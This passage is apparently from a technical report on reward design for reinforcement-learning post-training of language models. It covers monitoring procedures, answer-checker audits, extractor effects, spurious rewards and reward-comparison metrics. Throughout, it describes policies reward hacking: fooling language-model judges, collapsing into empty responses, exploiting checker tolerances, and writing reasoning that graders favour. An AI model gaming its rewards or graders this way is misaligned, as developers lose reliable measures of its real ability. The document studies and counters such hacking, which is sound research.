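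Even a correctness check no longer constrains the learned score once every response to a prompt passes. One method described by Gupta and Joshi avoids this by using a model's scores for reasoning steps only when every response to a prompt fails the rule check. This prevented the gaming that occurred when such a model supplied the whole reward. In one case, that gaming lowered accuracy on school-level maths from 71.1% to 31.2%. But with this method, the policy can't learn from the model which correct answers are clearer.

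### A monitoring procedure

Before training, the developer should set aside several hundred prompts and decide how often to test the policy on them. Mahmoud and colleagues used 300 prompts and tested every 25 steps. Waiting several hundred steps between tests can be too long. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately gave judges eight biases, and policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps.

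At each test, the developer plots each reward component separately, before weighting or normalisation. Model-graded rules, easy prompts and hard prompts each need their own curves. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) mentions a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and recommends looking at the reward components first when this happens.

A judge from a different model family should then compare the policy's responses with the starting model's, without seeing the rubric. This judge can also fail. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine frontier judges gave only about as much information as two independent ones. In another study, policies trained against reasoning models also learned to fool the judge reserved for evaluation. People therefore need to read some responses at each test, including a random sample, those with the highest rewards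 and those on which the signals disagree most.

The developer also tracks length, language, formatting, empty responses and common opening phrases. If one of these features becomes much more common, the developer can label some of the responses that have it and calculate its conditional advantage. The developer can also have a model rephrase the responses, then score them again. When researchers did this with a policy trained using rewards from a model that scores reasoning steps, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so wording accounted for much of the gain.

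The curves often suggest where to look first.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| One component rises while the others stall | Effort has moved to the cheaper signal | How often each signal varies within a group |
| Nearly every response passes, but trusted accuracy is flat | The policy triggers a false positive | Words or formats shared by wrong answers that pass |
| The learned score rises, but people prefer earlier responses | Over-optimisation | The highest-scoring responses |
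| Rubric score and length rise, but a judge without the rubric prefers the starting model | The rubric omits important faults | The weight on criteria that penalise errors |

The developer should write down the stopping rule before the run starts. A reasonable rule is to stop when the independent score is below its best value by more than the margin of error in three tests in a row while the training reward is still rising. The developer then keeps the best checkpoint. With 300 prompts, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. Smaller tests can mislead. Verma found that the ranking from 36 samples changed with 500. If the policy tampers with its tests or gets rewards for empty responses, the developer should stop the run immediately.

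For rubric rewards, Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They let the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then calculate

Δ = average per token of [log π(response | prompt) − log π(response | prompt and rubric)]

Δ is usually negative, and it moves towards zero as the policy becomes more likely to write such responses without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, Δ peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the reward from the frontier models. With the weak judge, the training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it gave no reason to stop. Since Δ depends on the rubric, it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

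### Remedies during training

A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, whether or not the reward is accurate there. Gradient regularisation instead penalises steepness. Ackermann and colleagues maximise

J − γ · ‖∇J‖²

where J is the expected reward, ∇J its gradient and γ the strength of the penalty. They argue that exploits often lie on narrow peaks, where a small change in the response produces a large change in reward. To estimate the extra term, they calculate the gradient at the current parameters and again after a small step, and use the difference.

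| Reward | Policy and measure | Before | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward model | 3 billion parameters, win rate | 26.3% | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |
| Rule check | 1.5 billion parameters, maths accuracy | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language-model judge | 1.5 billion parameters, maths accuracy | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The choice of penalty mattered most with the judge and least with the rule check. The extra computation is small, because updating the policy took 150 milliseconds instead of 60, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds. The size of the gradient also rose as the policy began to exploit the judge, so it is worth logging. But the method may not help if the reward is wrong over a broad range of responses, as could happen with a rubric that always favours longer answers.

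Developers can also retrain the judge on the exploits that policies discover. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that returned only a yes or no. Five of the ten training runs against it on competition maths collapsed, mostly into empty responses. Retraining the judge cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found exploits that worked against the retrained judge between 8.75% and 31% of the time, so developers need to keep retraining it as policies change.

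Occasional access to a trusted checker can help. Egashira and colleagues found that when they used one every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed, but they had to use it every second step to prevent a collapse. In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. Fixing the faulty check is better where possible. In one set of tool-use tests, more secure graders reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering task success.

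*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, September 2026) discusses another practice, hiding the policy's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before its answer) from graders. If the reasoning affects the reward, the policy can learn to write reasoning that graders score highly, which makes the reasoning less useful for discovering exploits. The judge that the policy fooled with brackets and tags read the reasoning, as did DeepSeek's safety reward model. However, a grader that can't see the reasoning can't penalise a flawed derivation behind a correct answer. A separate monitor can still read the reasoning and alert the developer, as long as its verdicts don't enter the reward.

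## Why different reward definitions make results hard to compare

Suppose two projects both describe their reward as "accuracy plus preference". Each adds a rule check's result to a learned score with equal weight, and both use the same reward model. The reference answer to a maths problem is 12,500. Response X gives 12,500 in a sentence, and response Y gives 12,501 in a box. The first project's checker checks only boxed answers and accepts any number within 0.01% of the reference, so X scores 0 and Y scores 1. The second project's checker also checks answers in sentences and requires the exact value, so X scores 1 and Y scores 0. If the learned scores are 0.6 for X and 0.4 for Y, the totals are 0.6 and 1.4 in the first project, and 1.6 and 0.4 in the second. GRPO would then push the first project's policy towards the wrong answer and the second's towards the right one.

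These two projects are invented, but each property of their checkers comes from software that researchers use.

### Where definitions diverge

Reward fragmentation can enter at any layer of the reward definition. The table gives two plausible choices for each.

| Layer | One project | Another project |
|---|---|---|
| Answer extraction | Reads only the last box | Also reads answers stated in the text |
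| Equivalence rule | Compares tidied-up strings | Compares values within a tolerance |
| Cut-off responses | Scores them 0 | Leaves them out of the update |
| Reward-model version | First release | Later release with almost the same name |
| Grader prompt | Asks whether the rule holds | Also requires a concise response |
| Weights | Adds the learned score to every response | Counts it only for correct responses |
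| Scaling | Divides by the group's standard deviation | Only subtracts the group's mean |
| KL penalty | β of 0.04 | No penalty |

Some of these seemingly minor choices have large effects. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that answer extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points. By comparison, HERO's score bands improve on the plain rule check by 3.7 points on easily checked maths problems.

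Projects must also choose how to handle a response that hits the length limit before giving an answer. Scoring it 0 penalises the policy for reasoning that may have been sound, which Gupta and Joshi describe as a source of noise in the reward. Leaving such responses out of the update helps when the limit is short but not when it is long, so one project's choice may not suit another with a different limit.

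Papers that use a language model as the grader need to name it, because models differ in which responses they accept. In a test that Gupta and Joshi cover, researchers gave judges responses made up of only a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. Llama-3-70B accepted 80.6% of them on average, and GPT-4o accepted 14.6%. The grader's prompt can also affect results. In *AutoRule*, one instruction to pass only concise responses may account for much of the reported gain.

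Switching to a new version of a reward model can change how much the rule-based and learned rewards each influence the total, even if their assigned weights stay the same. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, scored the same large set of one-token replies with two versions of a 27-billion-parameter reward model from the developer Skywork. The scores had a mean of −30.4 and a variance of 12.0 with the first version, and a mean of −9.3 and a variance of 1.0 with the second. If half of a group's responses pass a rule check worth 1 point, the rule reward has a variance of 0.25. If it is also uncorrelated with the learned reward, it supplies about 2% of the variance of the summed reward with the first version and about 20% with the second. These percentages are only an illustration, because whole responses won't have the same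 spread as single tokens. GRPO removes the shift in the mean, but the shift would still affect methods that apply a fixed threshold to the learned reward or multiply the two rewards.

The KL penalty can make reported rewards incomparable. Some projects subtract it from the reward and others keep it separate, so a published reward curve may or may not include it. Other training settings affect how much harm reward errors do. In Gupta and Joshi's experiments, which used a KL penalty and no clipping, randomly flipping rewards lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. In a short test with flipped rewards, restoring the clipping raised the score by about 6 points.

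### An audit of four answer checkers

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026), by an independent researcher, is the most detailed comparison of answer checkers so far. Xin applied 43 kinds of rewrite to 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from maths datasets. A checker should accept rewrites that keep the meaning, such as adding a full stop, and reject those that change it, such as adding 1 to a number. The kind of rewrite determines the correct verdict, so nobody has to label the results.

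Running four checkers on these pairs produced 307,420 verdicts. Two are configurations of Math-Verify, a Hugging Face library. One reads LaTeX, the usual notation for typeset mathematics, and the other reads only plain expressions. The third checker, derived from the DeepSeekMath code, cleans up strings before comparing them. The fourth is a cascade that compares strings, then numerical values, then symbolic expressions.

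The table shows how often each checker accepted rewrites that kept the meaning. The middle column is calculated from Xin's figures for each kind of rewrite.

| Checker | Forms it claims to handle | All 31,266 pairs | Forms it claims to handle, no synthetic answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| String comparison | 95.2% | 87.0% | 87.8% |
| Cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% | 88.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX | 79.9% | 79.9% | 84.1% |
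| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 41.7% | 57.5% |

Xin's spread of 53.8% to 95.2%, described as a result on identical inputs, excludes the forms that each checker doesn't claim to handle, so the inputs differ between checkers. On identical inputs, the range is 42% to 87%. Without the synthetic answers, the spread narrows to about 31 points and the top two checkers swap places. The gap between the two Math-Verify configurations stays large throughout.

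Math-Verify's LaTeX and plain configurations disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. Their acceptance rates imply that about 44% of the pairs passed only the LaTeX configuration and about 6% passed only the plain one, so neither is a stricter version of the other. If a paper reports using Math-Verify without giving the configuration, readers can't tell which answers were counted as correct.

Differences in whitespace and punctuation, which don't change the mathematical answer, accounted for 93.0% of the LaTeX configuration's rejections, 74.1% of the plain configuration's and 50.3% of the string comparison's. For example, both Math-Verify configurations accepted one half written as a LaTeX fraction but rejected it when a full stop followed. The percentages partly reflect the design of the test, because about half of all the test pairs were rewrites of this kind, and a real policy may rarely put a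 full stop after its answer.

The cascade accepted every equivalent answer for which it returned a verdict, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of the pairs, mostly because it couldn't parse them. The training code then has to treat a missing verdict as a wrong answer or discard the response, which is one more choice that a paper can leave out.

The cascade was also the only checker that accepted numbers that were off by one. It accepted all of them when the reference was 10,000 or more and none when it was smaller, because its numerical step allows a relative error of 0.01%, which is exactly the difference between 10,000 and 10,001. The average error rate over all sizes was 16.0%, which hides this threshold. A developer who tested the checker only on references below 10,000 would miss the problem.

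Checkers can disagree without any of them being defective. The string comparison accepted no boxed answers, because it is meant to run after another program has removed the box, while the LaTeX configuration accepted 75.1% of them. The LaTeX configuration also accepted all numbers in scientific notation, while the other Math-Verify configuration accepted none. A developer who swaps one checker for another without adjusting the extraction step can therefore change the reward greatly.

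The audit has one author, covers only open-source checkers and includes no training runs. Real policies also don't produce the 43 kinds of rewrite in equal numbers. The results show that the same answer can earn different rewards, but they don't show how much that would change a trained policy or its benchmark score.

### One set of outputs, several different gains

*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, October 2026) measured how much the choice of answer extractor changes a reported gain. It compared Qwen2.5-7B with a version that other researchers had trained on maths with verifiable rewards, using 500 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The trained model scored 30.6 points higher when the extractor read only boxed answers. On the same outputs, it scored 9.8 points higher with Lyu's own extractor, which also reads answers stated in the text.

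The original model often ended with a sentence such as "The correct answer is B". Reinforcement learning trained it to put the B in a box instead, where the first extractor searches for the answer.

The 9.8-point gain is probably too high as well. With an extractor from the Qwen2.5-Math code, which also reads letters elsewhere in the text, such as an option written on its own line, the gain was only 1.0 point. With one from OpenAI's simple-evals code, which looks for a line starting with "Answer:", there was a loss of 1.8 points, but the models hadn't been prompted to write such a line.

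Lyu repeated the comparison with four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. The average gain was 22.5 points with extractors copied from public code and 4.0 points with the tolerant extractor. In the pooled results, 82% of the gain measured with the public-code extractors came from format. This share was 77% when language models replaced the tolerant extractor on a sample of the responses. Across all combinations of models, benchmarks and prompts, the highest and lowest gains from different extractors on the same outputs typically differed by 15 points.

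The effect depends on how the two models write. On ordinary maths problems, both models boxed nearly all their answers, and the extractors that read only the last box showed almost no gain from format. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, format explained only 2.1% of the gain, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Lyu also chose the prompts and applied the box-reading extractors to benchmarks for which their developers don't use them, so the 82% doesn't estimate how inflated published gains are. But at least 13 of the 17 multiple-choice results that Lyu found in recent releases came from extracting answers from generated text, so the same problem could arise there.

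### When training and evaluation share a grader

The training reward and the evaluation grader have different purposes, but as Xin points out, the same verifiers serve as both. If the two share an error, the policy can learn to benefit from it during training, and the result then registers as progress in the evaluation.

Suppose a policy gets half of its answers right and boxes 60% of its answers, regardless of whether they are correct. A grader that checks only boxed answers scores it at 30%. After training with that grader as the reward, the policy still gets half of its answers right but boxes all of them, so its score rises to 50%. A grader that also checked text outside the box would show no gain. This effect may have contributed to a result that Lyu cites, in which a reward for merely producing a box raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 13.8 points, about half the gain from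 rewarding correct answers.

With the leaky Python tests described earlier, a separate grader exposed the difference. Gupta and Joshi report that training reward rose by 8.37 points, compared with a difference of 0.20 points on held-out problems. Evaluating with the leaky tests could have made the policy look much better than it was. Among preference-based results, DeepSeek's gain on Arena-Hard is hard to interpret for a similar reason.

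Evaluating with a different grader from the one used in training can still be unfair. The simple-evals extractor gave the trained models exactly 0% in most of the comparisons it scored on unfamiliar benchmarks, because the models boxed their answers. A mismatch between the training and evaluation graders can thus make a change of format look like a loss of ability. If two projects each evaluate with their own training reward, a difference between their scores could come from the policies, the graders or both.

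### Reward models with similar aims rank replies differently

Learned scores add a source of disagreement that rescaling can't remove. Christian and colleagues used ten open reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary (about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens) as a reply to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Nine of the models were in the top 20 of the RewardBench leaderboard, and the tenth was the best model with 2 billion parameters.

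Two reward models from the same developer ranked words very differently. The one built on Gemma 2 scored "love", "wonder" and "hope" highly, while the one built on Llama 3.2 ranked "freedom" first, ahead of "love", and also scored "opportunity" and "discovery" highly. The lowest-ranked items were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mostly fragments of computer code in the Llama-based model. Some names for minority groups also ranked near the bottom, such as "homosexuals" in the Llama-based model. Christian and colleagues suspect that these names appear too often in the rejected examples of the training data.

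The study compared whole rankings with Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two models put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. All the correlations were positive but varied considerably. Models with similar leaderboard positions tended to agree more. The underlying language model also seemed to matter a little, but the evidence for that was weak once leaderboard position was taken into account.

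The experiment scored single tokens, but these reward models were trained on whole responses, so it doesn't show how often they would disagree about responses in a real training run. It does undermine the assumption that any highly ranked reward model will do. Even if a developer gives two reward models' scores the same mean and variance, GRPO will push the policies in opposite directions when the models rank two responses differently.

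### The dispute over spurious rewards

Even if a paper defines its reward completely and measures the gain fairly, the reward may not have caused the gain. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the reward depended on correct answers. The same kind of training often produced no gain with Llama 3 or OLMo 2.

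Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so on average they should not move the policy in any particular direction. Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to GRPO's clipping rule. With a typical clipping range of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.1 reaches the upper limit at 0.12, and the incentive to raise it further disappears. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never limits increases. Training can therefore strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason by writing code without running it, which in that model is correlated with correct answers. The share of such responses rose from 65% to over 90%.

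Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found a similar bias in a much simpler setting. They gave each algorithm two options that were equally good on average. GRPO drifted towards the option it was more likely to choose at the start, while REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, behaved as expected. An effect of the algorithm can therefore be mistaken for an effect of the reward.

Other researchers suspect that Qwen2.5 had memorised the benchmark problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, but in none on a benchmark released after the model. They then trained the model on randomly generated arithmetic, which it can't have memorised, and only correct rewards steadily improved its performance. *Spurious Rewards Paradox*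 (2026) likewise proposes that spurious rewards lead Qwen2.5 to retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

This evidence makes MATH-500 a poor test for Qwen2.5 models, but it doesn't settle the cause. Long arithmetic problems differ from competition problems in other ways besides being new to the model, so the model's useful habits might not help there either. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that its training data don't overlap with Qwen2.5-Math's and attributes the effect of random rewards to clipping and the diversity of the model's outputs. But even without that overlap, the model could still have seen the test problems.

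Some of the gain might be possible without training. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template, which wraps the question in a fixed format, lowered the untrained model's score. Much of the apparent improvement from training only restored the model's performance without the template. Shao's team reports in *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* that a prompt unrelated to the task raised the untrained model's MATH-500 score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven papers on reinforcement learning and found that most reported much lower starting scores than official or standardised evaluations. They name answer parsing, length limits and prompts among the likely causes. In several cases, the trained model scored below a properly evaluated starting model.

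The starting model affects results even when everything else is fixed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo 2 on the same stored responses with the same random rewards, and the outcomes differed. One checkpoint came from the end of the model's main pre-training and the other from 5 billion tokens later. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage or Method?*, connect conflicting results in this field to how well the model already suits the task.

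These explanations can all be partly true. A new reward that raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score by 20 points would have done no better than random rewards. To credit the reward for a gain, researchers need at least a run with random rewards, a well-prompted starting model as a baseline, a second model family, and problems that the models can't have seen.

*Tulu 3* and Pyatkin et al. disagree on whether adding a learned score to a rule check helps, but they used different prompts, formulas and measures of success. Both results may be right, but they don't show which of these differences led to the disagreement.

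### Why one shared reward would not be the answer

If every project used the same reward, their results would be easier to compare, but they would also share its errors. If every project had adopted the cascade, every policy could have learned that answers above 10,000 can be off by one, and no comparison between projects would have revealed the flaw. The other three checkers in Xin's audit rejected such answers, so evaluating the policies with any of them could have exposed it. Success under several independent rewards is also better evidence for a method than a larger gain under one.

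However, the rewards have to be independent to work as a cross-check. The nine judges mentioned earlier gave only about as much information as two, so they would be a much weaker check than nine independent judges. Two reward models built on the same language model may also inherit some of the same biases.

Different tasks also need different rewards. Wu notes in the survey *Sailing by the Stars* that rewards without a trained model tend to be specific to one task and don't generalise well. Huang and colleagues found that the rule-based checkers they tested missed far more correct answers in science than in maths, so making a maths checker the standard for science would make its mistakes part of the standard. A hospital and a software company also have good reasons to want different things from a reply. Their rewards can differ as long as other researchers can see how, and can test both policies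 with the same graders.

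## Making results comparable across projects

Other researchers can't see how two rewards differ unless both projects describe them in full. Even then, they can't tell from the descriptions how much the differences matter. Projects can find out by grading each other's models or measuring the distance between their reward functions, and they can avoid some differences by sharing code.

### A record of the reward

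Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that covers the verifier, its errors, the training run, the evaluation and the data. Xin recommends reporting the verifier's identity, version, extraction configuration, runtime and coverage (the share of responses that get any verdict). Both lists concern verifiers, so reports on combined rewards also need to cover the reward model, the formula, the normalisation and the KL penalty.

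The table is a record for an invented project that trains an 8-billion-parameter model on maths using a rule result r and a learned score s.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prompts | 20,000 problems; two people checked 500 reference answers and corrected 9 |
| Answer extraction | The last box, or the text after "the answer is" if there is no box |
| Rule check | Math-Verify 0.8.0, LaTeX configuration, parser runtime 4.13.2, limit of 5 seconds per answer |
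| Coverage | 98.8% at the start, 99.2% at the end; no verdict scores 0 |
| Cut-off responses | Limit of 8,192 tokens; score 0 |
| Rule errors at the start | False positives 1%, false negatives 9%, J = 0.90 ± 0.03 |
| Rule errors at the end | False positives 3%, false negatives 6%, J = 0.91 ± 0.03 |
| Learned score | Reward model's name, release and file checksum; s₀ is the average score of eight responses from the starting model to the same prompt |
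| Formula | R = r + 0.5 · sigmoid(s − s₀) |
| Normalisation | Groups of 16; subtract the mean, no division by the standard deviation |
| KL penalty | β = 0.01 as a separate loss term; the reference model stays fixed |
| Training results | Three random seeds; final and best checkpoints; trusted accuracy plotted beside the reward |
| Evaluation grader | Language model with the reference answer; name, version and full prompt; not part of the reward |
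| Baselines | Well-prompted starting model, random reward, format-only reward |
| Other tests | Second model family; problems newer than both models; results for each problem |
| Release | Code, configuration files and all verdicts |

Xin used one version of the parser runtime, the software that reads the LaTeX, throughout the audit because its behaviour differs between versions. Coverage needs its own row because a crash can look like a correct rejection. A checker that crashes on every wrong answer of some type accepts none of them, so its false-positive rate on that type would be 0%.

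The table lists false positives and false negatives separately because a change in either may not show up in J. In the example, the false-positive rate triples during training while J hardly changes. That could be an early sign that the policy has found something to exploit.

Results for individual problems can reveal damage that an average hides. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which training made a model lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and gain it for only 0.7%, while accuracy on single attempts stayed level or rose. They also ask for results from more than one model family; 44 of the 46 studies in their survey that train a policy use a Qwen model.

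Some projects have no reference answers and instead treat the policy's most common answer as correct. They should report how often the reward is right, which can differ greatly from how often the majority answer is right. In one case, 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong responses rarely matched the wrong majority answer and so were still marked wrong. Reward accuracy can also fall during training. In another run, it dropped from about 80% to 48% within about 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

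Most of the record can come from configuration files. The error rates take more work, since someone has to label about 800 responses before training and another 800 afterwards. The items in the protocol are based on problems in individual studies, and no one has yet tested whether following it makes results more comparable across projects.

### Grading each other's models

Gupta and Joshi mention a training method that scored differently in two papers because each used a different evaluation grader. Cross-scoring deals with this by grading every model under every project's reward and under a grader that no project used in training.

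Suppose two projects start from the same model and each trains it with its own reward. They then grade the starting model and both trained models on the same 500 new problems.

| Model | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Accuracy under an unused grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.70 | 4.0 | 48% |
| Model 1, trained on Reward 1 | 1.30 | 4.3 | 55% |
| Model 2, trained on Reward 2 | 0.85 | 6.0 | 61% |

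Each model scores higher than the other under the reward it was trained on. This is weak evidence about which model is better, because training on a badly flawed reward would also raise a model's score under that reward. Model 1's gain of 0.60 and Model 2's gain of 2.0 are not comparable because the rewards have different scales.

The other two scores are more useful. Model 1 gained 0.3 under Reward 2, and Model 2 gained 0.15 under Reward 1, so each seems to have learned something that the other project also rewards. If Model 1 had fallen below 4.0 under Reward 2, it would have learned something that Reward 2 penalises. That might be an exploit of Reward 1, or the projects might have different goals. People would have to read the responses on which the rewards disagree most to find out.

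Model 2 scores 6 points higher on the unused grader. With 500 problems, the margin of error on that gap is also about 6 points (somewhat less if both models tend to solve the same problems), so the lead could be due to chance. With 2,000 problems, the margin would be about 3 points. A win for Model 2 under both rewards would have been stronger evidence, because Model 2 would have beaten Model 1 on the reward Model 1 was trained on.

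Even then, the table would compare models and not rewards, because the projects may have used different prompts, algorithms or numbers of steps. To attribute the lead to Reward 2, one team has to train the same starting model with each reward and keep everything else fixed, preferably with several seeds.

Cross-scoring each component of the reward also helps. In the earlier example with the answers 12,500 and 12,501, separate columns for the rule result and the learned score would show that the projects' rewards differ only in their rule checks.

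Graders that expect different formats can make a good model look bad, as Lyu found. Projects should therefore either ask for the format each grader expects or extract answers in a common way, and then report both the original and adjusted scores.

A grader that no project used can still be unreliable. Gupta and Joshi report that the policies mentioned earlier that fooled a judge reserved for evaluation reached a win rate of 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard. A sample of human judgements and a grader of a different type are both useful safeguards. For maths, the grader could be a symbolic program if both rewards relied on language models.

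Cross-scoring takes little compute, because each model only has to generate its responses once and no training is needed. A company that can't publish its reward model can still take part by scoring the other projects' responses itself and releasing the scores.

### Why a weight means nothing without β

A record can also show directly that two differently written rewards ask for the same policy. The argument starts from the KL-penalised objective. For one prompt, it is the sum over all responses y of

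π(y) · [R(y) − β · log(π(y) / π₀(y))]

where π is the policy, π₀ the reference model and R the combined reward. The formula for the ideal policy, given earlier without proof, is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) / Z

where Z is the sum of π₀(y) · exp(R(y) / β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

R(y) = β · log(π*(y) / π₀(y)) + β · log Z

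Putting this back into the objective leaves

β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if the two policies are the same, so the best policy is π*.

Adding a constant c to the final reward of every response to this prompt multiplies both exp(R(y) / β) and Z by exp(c / β), so c cancels and the optimum stays the same. Adding c to s before multiplying by the rule result changes the optimum, because only passing responses receive c.

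Doubling the reward has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, because both change the exponent from R / β to 2R / β. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the starting model and one scores 1 point higher. With β = 1, the optimal policy chooses the higher-scoring response 73% of the time. Doubling the reward or halving β raises this to 88%.

A weight alone therefore does not measure how strongly the optimum favours a signal over staying close to the reference model. The number to compare is the weight divided by β. Here q is the sigmoid term in the record above, and projects B and C are variations on that record.

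| Project | Reward | β | Rule weight / β | Learned weight / β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, from the record | r + 0.5q | 0.01 | 100 | 50 |
| B | 2r + q | 0.02 | 100 | 50 |
| C | r + 0.5q | 0.001 | 1,000 | 500 |

Projects A and B have the same optimum even though they report different weights. Project C reports the same weights as A, but its reward counts ten times as much relative to the penalty as A's does.

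Resetting the reference model also changes the effective β. If training reached the optimum and that policy then became the new reference, the next optimum would be proportional to π₀(y) · exp(2R(y) / β). After k such stages, the effect would be equivalent to dividing β by k. DeepSeek reset the reference model every 400 steps for R1-Zero, so its β of 0.001 isn't comparable with the same β in a run with a fixed reference. The record should include the reset schedule.

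GRPO usually divides by the group's standard deviation, so the penalty's effective weight relative to the original reward is β multiplied by that standard deviation. In the earlier example with four answers, the standard deviation was about 0.49 when two passed the rule and 0.011 when all four passed. The same β was therefore about 44 times weaker in the second group. A project that uses this division should report typical standard deviations along with β.

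These results describe the optimum, and real runs may stop far from it. With β = 0.04, a 1-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response by e²⁵, or about 72 billion, at the optimum. A short run won't get near that, so the learning rate and the number of steps also affect the final policy. Without a KL penalty, the formula doesn't apply.

### Measuring the distance between rewards: EPIC and STARC

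Two rewards can differ by more than a shift or a change of scale. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced EPIC (equivalent-policy invariant comparison), which measures how far apart two rewards are without training a policy on either.

EPIC first removes differences that don't affect which policy is best. In a navigation task, for instance, a developer might pay a robot for each step towards its goal and charge it the same amount for each step away. Under the right conditions, such payments cancel over a whole journey and leave the best route unchanged. EPIC subtracts them from both rewards, and then calculates the distance

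d = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards over a chosen set of situations. The distance is 0 if the rewards differ only by a shift and a positive scale, about 0.71 if they are uncorrelated and 1 if they are exact opposites.

When a language model gets one score for a complete response, there are no intermediate steps to adjust for, and only the constant for each prompt has to be removed. A developer can do this by subtracting each prompt's average reward, and then correlate what remains. For the five answers A to E from the section on formulas, the score bands are a distance of 0.13 from the product with a squashed score and 0.50 from the raw sum. The score bands and the product look quite different as formulas, but they are close together, as expected, because both put every passing answer first.

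The distance also reflects the size of the gaps between scores, which a ranking leaves out. In the earlier example, one reward model scores the three responses 3, 2 and 0, and the other scores them 3, 0.1 and 0. They rank the responses in the same order, but the distance between the models is 0.34.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023) developed a family of distances called STARC (standardised reward comparison). A STARC distance also removes differences that don't affect the ranking of policies. It then divides each reward by a measure of its size and calculates how far apart the results are. For responses to a single prompt, one natural version is twice the EPIC distance, so the choice between them matters mainly for agents that act over many steps.

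STARC has an advantage over EPIC because its distance bounds worst-case regret from both above and below, a guarantee that Skalse and colleagues found EPIC lacks. Regret here is the value a policy can lose under one reward while it improves under the other. A small STARC distance means the worst-case regret is small relative to the range of the reward, and a large distance means some change of policy would cause a large regret.

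Both teams experimented on small synthetic problems and simulated control tasks, and applications to language models seem to be rare. Christian and colleagues, for instance, used Kendall's tau to compare reward models. Nobody can score every possible response, so in practice the distance has to be calculated from a sample, and it can miss an exploit that isn't in that sample. If neither project's sample contains an empty answer, a reward that favors empty answers can look almost identical to one that doesn't. The sample should therefore include responses from the starting model and from every trained model, and a separate distance should be calculated for each source.

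Both measures also ignore scale, so the distance between R and 2R is 0 even though they have different optimal policies at the same β. The theory behind them assumes that a policy's value depends only on the reward, with no KL penalty. A project that reports a distance should also report its reward weights divided by β.

### What shared libraries standardise

Projects could avoid many accidental differences by running the same code. In the libraries below, an environment bundles a set of tasks, any tools the model can use and the code that scores the result. These libraries mainly share a way of connecting an environment to a training program. Whoever writes the environment still defines the reward.

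The company Prime Intellect develops a library called verifiers. Prime Intellect's *Overview* describes an environment as tasks combined with a harness, the program the model runs in, such as a coding agent. Each run produces a trace that records its rewards, metrics and errors.

Developers write an environment's reward as a Python function. In the first example in Prime Intellect's *Environments*, a reply to an addition problem scores 1 only if the entire reply equals the answer, so "The answer is 4" would score 0. In another example, a language-model judge answers yes or no and the program searches the judge's answer for a lower-case "yes", so "Yes" would count as a no. These are only teaching examples, but a project could follow the library's format exactly and still have either problem.

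Prime Intellect also runs the Environments Hub, a registry that distributes environments as Python packages. It built the Hub partly because environments often work with only one training program. According to Prime Intellect's *Create & Upload Environment*, earlier versions of an environment remain available when a new one is released, and *Install & Use Environment* gives a command for installing a specific version.

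Projects that name the same environment version may still use different rewards. *verifiers 0.4.1* (Brown, 2026) requires Math-Verify 0.8.0 or later, so two projects that install the same environment months apart may get different checkers. An example in the upload guide takes a benchmark's code from its repository without naming a revision. Environment authors can also let users change the numerical tolerance or the judge model through a setting, which doesn't change the version number.

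Prime Intellect treats training environments and agent evaluations as basically the same thing, a dataset with a harness and scoring rules. Using one package for both saves work, but makes it easy to evaluate a policy with the grader it was trained on. Any gains from exploiting the grader's errors would then count as progress.

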